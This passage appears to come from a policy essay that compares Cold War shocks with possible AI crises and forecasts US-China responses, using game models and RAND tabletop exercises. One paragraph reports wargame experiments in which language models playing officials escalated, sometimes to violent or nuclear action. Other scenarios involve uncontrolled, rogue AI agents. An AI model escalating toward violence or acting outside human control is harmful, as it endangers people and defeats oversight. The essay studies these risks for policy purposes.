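The small sacrifice these measures required does not explain their timing, because they would have required just as little before the shocks. It may explain how much a shock can achieve. A frightened government can quickly accept a measure that requires little sacrifice, while a more demanding one seems to need better verification, a new leader or years of bargaining. Governments also weigh what their rival would lose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three reasons to negotiate, which are advantage, disarmament and stability, and finds all three behind Nixon's 1972 treaty on missile defence. An offer that benefits the side making it can therefore look like a trap to the other, as Eisenhower's proposal to stop missile tests did in 1958.

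### Slow learning and sudden shocks

Nye thinks that the United States and the Soviet Union gradually learned to manage nuclear weapons. In his 1987 article, which draws partly on conversations with officials and Soviet academics, he examines five subjects: the weapons' destructive power, keeping control of them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. He finds that the two countries learned more about some subjects than others, and that rules constrained them on particular subjects even though none governed the relationship as a whole.

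*Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* defines learning as new knowledge that gradually changes how governments see their interests, and says the superpowers took decades to adapt to nuclear weapons. Slow learning could explain part of the difference between the responses to Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis. In 1957 neither government had much experience of negotiating over nuclear weapons, but by 1962 they had spent four years negotiating over a test ban. A ready proposal may come largely from earlier talks that failed.

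Learning and shocks can both lead governments to negotiate. But if learning were the main cause, later shocks should generally lead to better agreements than earlier ones, and they do not do so consistently. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project led to no negotiation, and the AI agreements of 2023 to 2026 set no binding limits. Governments may have to learn again for each technology and each rival.

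Statistical research supports a more cautious conclusion about political shocks than the case histories do. Goertz and Diehl tested their proposal by comparing the dates of political shocks, including civil wars and new states' independence, with the dates when long rivalries began and ended. They also used event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of a change varies over time. They concluded that shocks were a "modest necessary condition" for a rivalry to start or end. This means that such changes seldom happen without a shock, but not that a shock usually produces one.

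A later study, *Integrating and Testing Models of Rivalry Duration*, weakens even this. It examined 63 long rivalries and found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely reasons for a rivalry to end. The results for shocks depended on how the study measured them. Rivalries also became more likely to end the longer they had lasted, which is compatible with either slow learning or exhaustion.

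Both studies concern much larger events than a satellite launch or a new AI model, and a much larger outcome than an agreement. The American–Soviet rivalry continued after every Cold War shock in the table. The studies are useful mainly as a warning that anyone who starts from a famous agreement and looks backwards will usually find a shock.

### How far to trust the comparison

The main pattern depends on a few scores that another reader could reasonably change. Six of the eleven shocks led to an agreement at level 2 or above, and five of those six revealed a shared danger. If the six agreements had been distributed at random among the eleven shocks, at least five would have followed shocks that revealed a shared danger about 7 per cent of the time.

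If a reader credits the 1963 resolution on orbiting bombs to improved relations after the Cuban missile crisis, and so scores Starfish Prime lower, the figure rises to about 18 per cent. Another reader might score Sputnik higher because of the 1958 Geneva talks on detecting nuclear tests, which the table leaves out because they were about bombs, not rockets or satellites. Counting the talks as level 2 would raise the original figure to about 20 per cent. Making both changes would raise it to about 39 per cent, which is weak evidence of anything.

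Even these figures are too generous, because the rows are not independent. The test ban influenced both the Cuban and the space cases, and one series of meetings between Trump and Xi led to all the agreements of 2026. The features are also related. A shared danger tends to attract scientists, who then write proposals, so a ready plan may sometimes result from an earlier shock of the same kind.

The outcomes were also known before the scoring began. Classifying each shock by what officials said before they responded gives some protection against hindsight, but talk of shared danger is easiest to notice in letters that led to a treaty. Historians have read Khrushchev's letters far more closely than the papers of officials whose warnings had no effect. In a fairer test, people who do not know the outcomes would score the shocks from documents of the time, and the cases would include alarms that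 hardly anyone remembers.

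## What alarming AI events are likely to lead to

Four of the six shocks that revealed a danger to both sides led to a communication channel, a joint statement or a treaty within a year. None of the five that showed only a rival's capability did. Because both groups are small, a common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each, giving probabilities of about 63 and 14 per cent. These are rough starting points for predicting how the United States and China would respond to the next alarming AI event, although the scores behind them are debatable.

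### Five forecasts

The forecasts assume that the two governments still have roughly the same arrangements as in late 2026: American chip controls, an incident channel without published rules, and an understanding on military AI that only Bessent has described. The percentages are judgements about the situation after a year.

| Event | First weeks | After a year | Confidence | What would count against the forecast |
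|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company releases a clearly stronger model than any American one | Accusations of copying and demands for tighter controls | New American restrictions or funding that officials justify by the model, and no agreed limits | 80% | Washington does neither, or both governments limit such models |
| AI agents accidentally cause serious damage across borders | A dispute over responsibility, then contact between officials | Agreed rules for reporting incidents, but no limits on agents | 60% | Retaliation, no new rules, or binding limits |
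| A non-state group uses AI in a major attack | Emergency restrictions on the model and some shared intelligence | Stricter access rules at home and a joint statement or procedure | 55% | No joint measure, or no new rules at home |
| Intelligence hints at a secret Chinese programme in which AI speeds up AI research | Secret briefings, leaks and calls for a crash programme | More American money and secrecy, and no agreement on such programmes | 75% | No increase in effort, or agreed inspections or limits |
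| A military AI system causes a near miss | Denials, then a call between leaders or defence officials | A new procedure or joint statement on military AI | 50% | No joint measure |

One surprise would not refute a 60 per cent forecast, but several would suggest that the reasoning was wrong.

The forecast of what would follow a stronger Chinese model is the most likely to be right, partly because the United States tightens its chip controls so often. It could tighten them again after a new model by coincidence, so only measures that officials justify by citing the model count towards the forecast. If the model could also help criminals attack American and Chinese banks, the chance of a joint measure by the two governments within a year might rise from about 10 to 40 per cent.

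If runaway AI agents caused damage, the response would depend most on who was blamed. The chance of new reporting rules might fall from 60 to 15 per cent if American officials believed that China had sent the agents deliberately, or rise to 75 per cent if American and Chinese technical staff had already drafted the rules.

An attack by terrorists or criminals would give the two governments a common enemy. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, by Hass and Chan, reports that American Treasury officials had named "security and threats from nonstate actors" as an area for cooperation before the May 2026 summit. But the attackers might well use a Chinese open model, since they could remove its safeguards. If Washington blamed the model's developer, the forecast probability of a joint measure would fall to perhaps 35 per cent, and restrictions on Chinese models would become more likely.

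Hints of a secret AI programme would create a situation like the missile gap, in which officials were unsure how strong the rival was and few people could check. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains two views of what makes such a situation dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage blames speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. A secret programme would also be fast, so it should worry both of them.

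Washington might still have time to do something other than race. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if AI took months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably notice an American programme and be able to respond, unless a sudden breakthrough surprised it. The United States should likewise be able to notice a Chinese programme and respond. Good evidence that the Chinese programme was well behind might lower the forecast probability of a larger American effort from 75 to 50 per cent.

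A near miss can change policy only if both governments know about it. The Soviet Union kept its false alarm of September 1983 secret for years, so the forecast assumes that both sides learn of the event within weeks. Even then they might not talk. Elmgren and Koh point out that China did not use a military telephone link to Washington during the dispute over its balloon in 2023. Having a text on human control ready might raise the chance of a joint measure to 60 per cent, while deaths on one side might lower it to 35 per cent.

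Such a near miss could begin without an order from anyone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played military and foreign policy officials. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study found similar behaviour in twelve newer models. All these models are now old, and the experiments simulated officials rather than weapons systems, so the results show that the danger is possible but not how likely it is.

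### The "suicide region"

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the most precise reason to doubt that a "warning shot" would slow a race. In the model, two players are close to building AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 20 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deploying reduces a player's payoff by 8, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, both players lose 100. The player who deploys first can expect 16 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of disaster and 8 for deployment, or −12. The player who waits gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is −20. Deploying first is therefore better than waiting, even though its expected payoff is negative.

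| | Disaster costs each player 100 | Disaster costs each player 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −12 | −32 |
| Wait while an equally safe rival deploys | −20 | −40 |
| **Advantage of going first** | **8** | **8** |
| Wait while a less safe rival deploys (60% chance of being safe) | −40 | −80 |
| **Advantage of going first** | **28** | **48** |

Doubling the harm from a disaster makes both choices worse by the same amount, so the advantage of going first stays at 8. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". In general, if V is the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the harm from a disaster to each player and I the cost of deployment, going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I and waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The advantage of going first is therefore πV − I, which doesn't depend on D.

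In the example, going first beats going second whenever the prize is worth more than 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 35. In the "suicide region" between those thresholds, each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse disaster makes this region larger by raising the upper threshold, which is 60 if a disaster causes a loss of 200.

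If a player thinks its rival's system is less safe than its own, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out, and a warning event can speed up the race. In the example, the advantage of going first rises from 28 to 48, and the player would deploy its system even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan notes that leaders of several AI companies have used roughly this argument to justify building powerful systems.

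The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player waits. If both could hold back, each would get 0, which is better than −12. In a model published by RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan acknowledges this finding but says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. A warning event might therefore help if it came early or with a way for both sides to stop.

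Tan also treats a warning event mainly as news about how bad a disaster would be. Such an event could instead show that AI systems are less safe than people thought. If both players lowered their estimate of safety from 80 to 50 per cent, going first would be better only if the prize exceeded 16, instead of 10. That would stop a race for a small prize, but not for one worth 20.

Tan would change the payoffs directly. In the example, a penalty of 200 paid only by the deployer would make the deployer act as if it counted the harm to both players. Giving the loser about 42 per cent of the prize would have the same effect. He concedes that nobody could post collateral for a global catastrophe, although smaller penalties would still discourage some unsafe deployments. Between two rival governments, there is also no obvious authority to collect the penalty or divide the prize.

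### What players did in exercises

Exercises give some idea of how officials might respond to events that have not happened. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions on nine AI crises by October 2025, to prepare for such crises, not to predict them. In a typical two-hour session, ten to sixteen players act as senior national security officials advising the American president, and the crisis changes halfway through.

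*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one of these scenarios, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Players who suspected China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Those who suspected terrorists wanted an international coalition that included China. Those who suspected a rogue AI wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

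The players considered these responses incompatible, which supports the forecast that blame would matter most. But they were advising on an invented crisis, and only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials. In the scenario, they also learned a week later that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A real investigation might take much longer, and Washington could act on the wrong theory before it ended.

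A secret programme resembles the scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within a year. Across six runs of the scenario, players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Many players wanted more investment and looser energy rules for American companies. These results fit the forecast of racing but suggest that racing would meet some opposition inside the government.

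The exercises show more disagreement about what to restrict when the attackers are non-state groups. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, and states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and their top priority was better disease surveillance.

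European officials faced a similar problem in three table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed model for cyberattacks, and then a competitor released an equally capable open model with few safeguards, which left the governments with much less control. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Joint measures are therefore more likely a year after an alarming event than in the first weeks.

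In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, players in the same room represent rival governments and companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The team's decision is some evidence that people in this position tend to race, but the higher risk of invasion is weaker evidence because it was announced by the moderator.

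Surveys provide limited evidence of how the public would respond to an alarming AI event. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, among seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference. A serious accident might therefore increase support for regulation in both China and the United States, the leading AI countries. But the survey question was whether AI requires regulation in general, and people can want rules at home while also wanting their country to beat its rival.

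### Would a warning event help?

A crisis can do some good by bringing attention, money and political will. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that past crises have made the world more resilient to cyberattacks. In 2017 malicious software disrupted hospitals across England and more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, and a more destructive attack followed weeks later. A well-handled AI crisis might similarly lead to new institutions and faster international cooperation. But resilience is much easier to achieve than limits on AI, because governments can improve their own defences without a rival's help.

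*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story with a more ambitious result, in which governments shut down every copy of a dangerous AI system, recognise that worse could follow, and agree to restrict the size of new training runs. The shutdown is plausible, since everyone would want the system gone. The restrictions are less plausible because each government would have to give something up, and no shock in the comparison produced a sacrifice of that size within two years.

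*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War and that verification and enforcement would make them more likely to do so again. It also acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond measures such as severe economic sanctions. Sanctions would be hard to use against China or the United States without hurting the country that imposed them.

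Tan's model is one reason for pessimism, and the slow response to the Castle Bravo test is another. Governments may also get used to small disasters. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If so, governments may come to see each one as a normal part of using AI rather than as a warning.

A warning event seems likely to help governments communicate and strengthen their defences, but unlikely to stop a race on its own. It would probably help most if both countries suffered from it, officials already had a plan, and investigators quickly showed that it was an accident.

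### What governments could prepare

Washington and Beijing could start by agreeing on what to report through their incident channel. In the European exercises, officials without agreed thresholds spent time debating whether they faced a crisis instead of responding to it. Elmgren and Koh suggest reporting sudden events that endanger lives or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. Neither country yet has a good system for learning of such events at home, but Elmgren and Koh think waiting for one would take too long.

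A harder problem is that Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about attribution out of the channel, while RAND's players most wanted to know who was responsible. Technical facts might still help the other side judge that for itself. Governments could also train teams to analyse an unfamiliar AI agent quickly, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. But Beijing would have little reason to trust the findings of American officials and an American company, especially if that company had built the agent.

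American and Chinese specialists could compare their safety tests before a crisis. The main objection is that safety work can spread dangerous abilities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers could use a test of hacking skills to train a model to hack, and that research into how models work has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Specialists could reduce this risk by sharing emergency procedures and general methods but not test questions.

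Diplomats could also draft limits on AI and ways to check compliance before there is much demand for either. Fujimoto and Benz think the techniques for checking are not ready. Inspectors identified missiles banned under the INF Treaty by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Fujimoto and Benz also note that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Officials could begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other about their military AI research, though each side might reveal only what it wanted the other to believe.

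Stronger defences would be useful no matter who caused the next crisis. RAND's players wanted better protection for power, water and military communications, and ways to shut down compromised machines. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open instead of trying to win the race. These defences would be expensive, and some players worried about how shutdown switches would affect security and civil rights. An attacker who gained control of a switch could use it to cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

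The most contentious preparations are for stopping a rival. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends diplomatic channels with China, but also an exercise on how the United States might prevent China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. Some strategists go further and want each country to deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead. A government might reasonably want a plan for the worst case, but if Beijing learned of an American plan for sabotage, it would have more reason to hide its work, and Washington would know even less about that work when the next alarm came.
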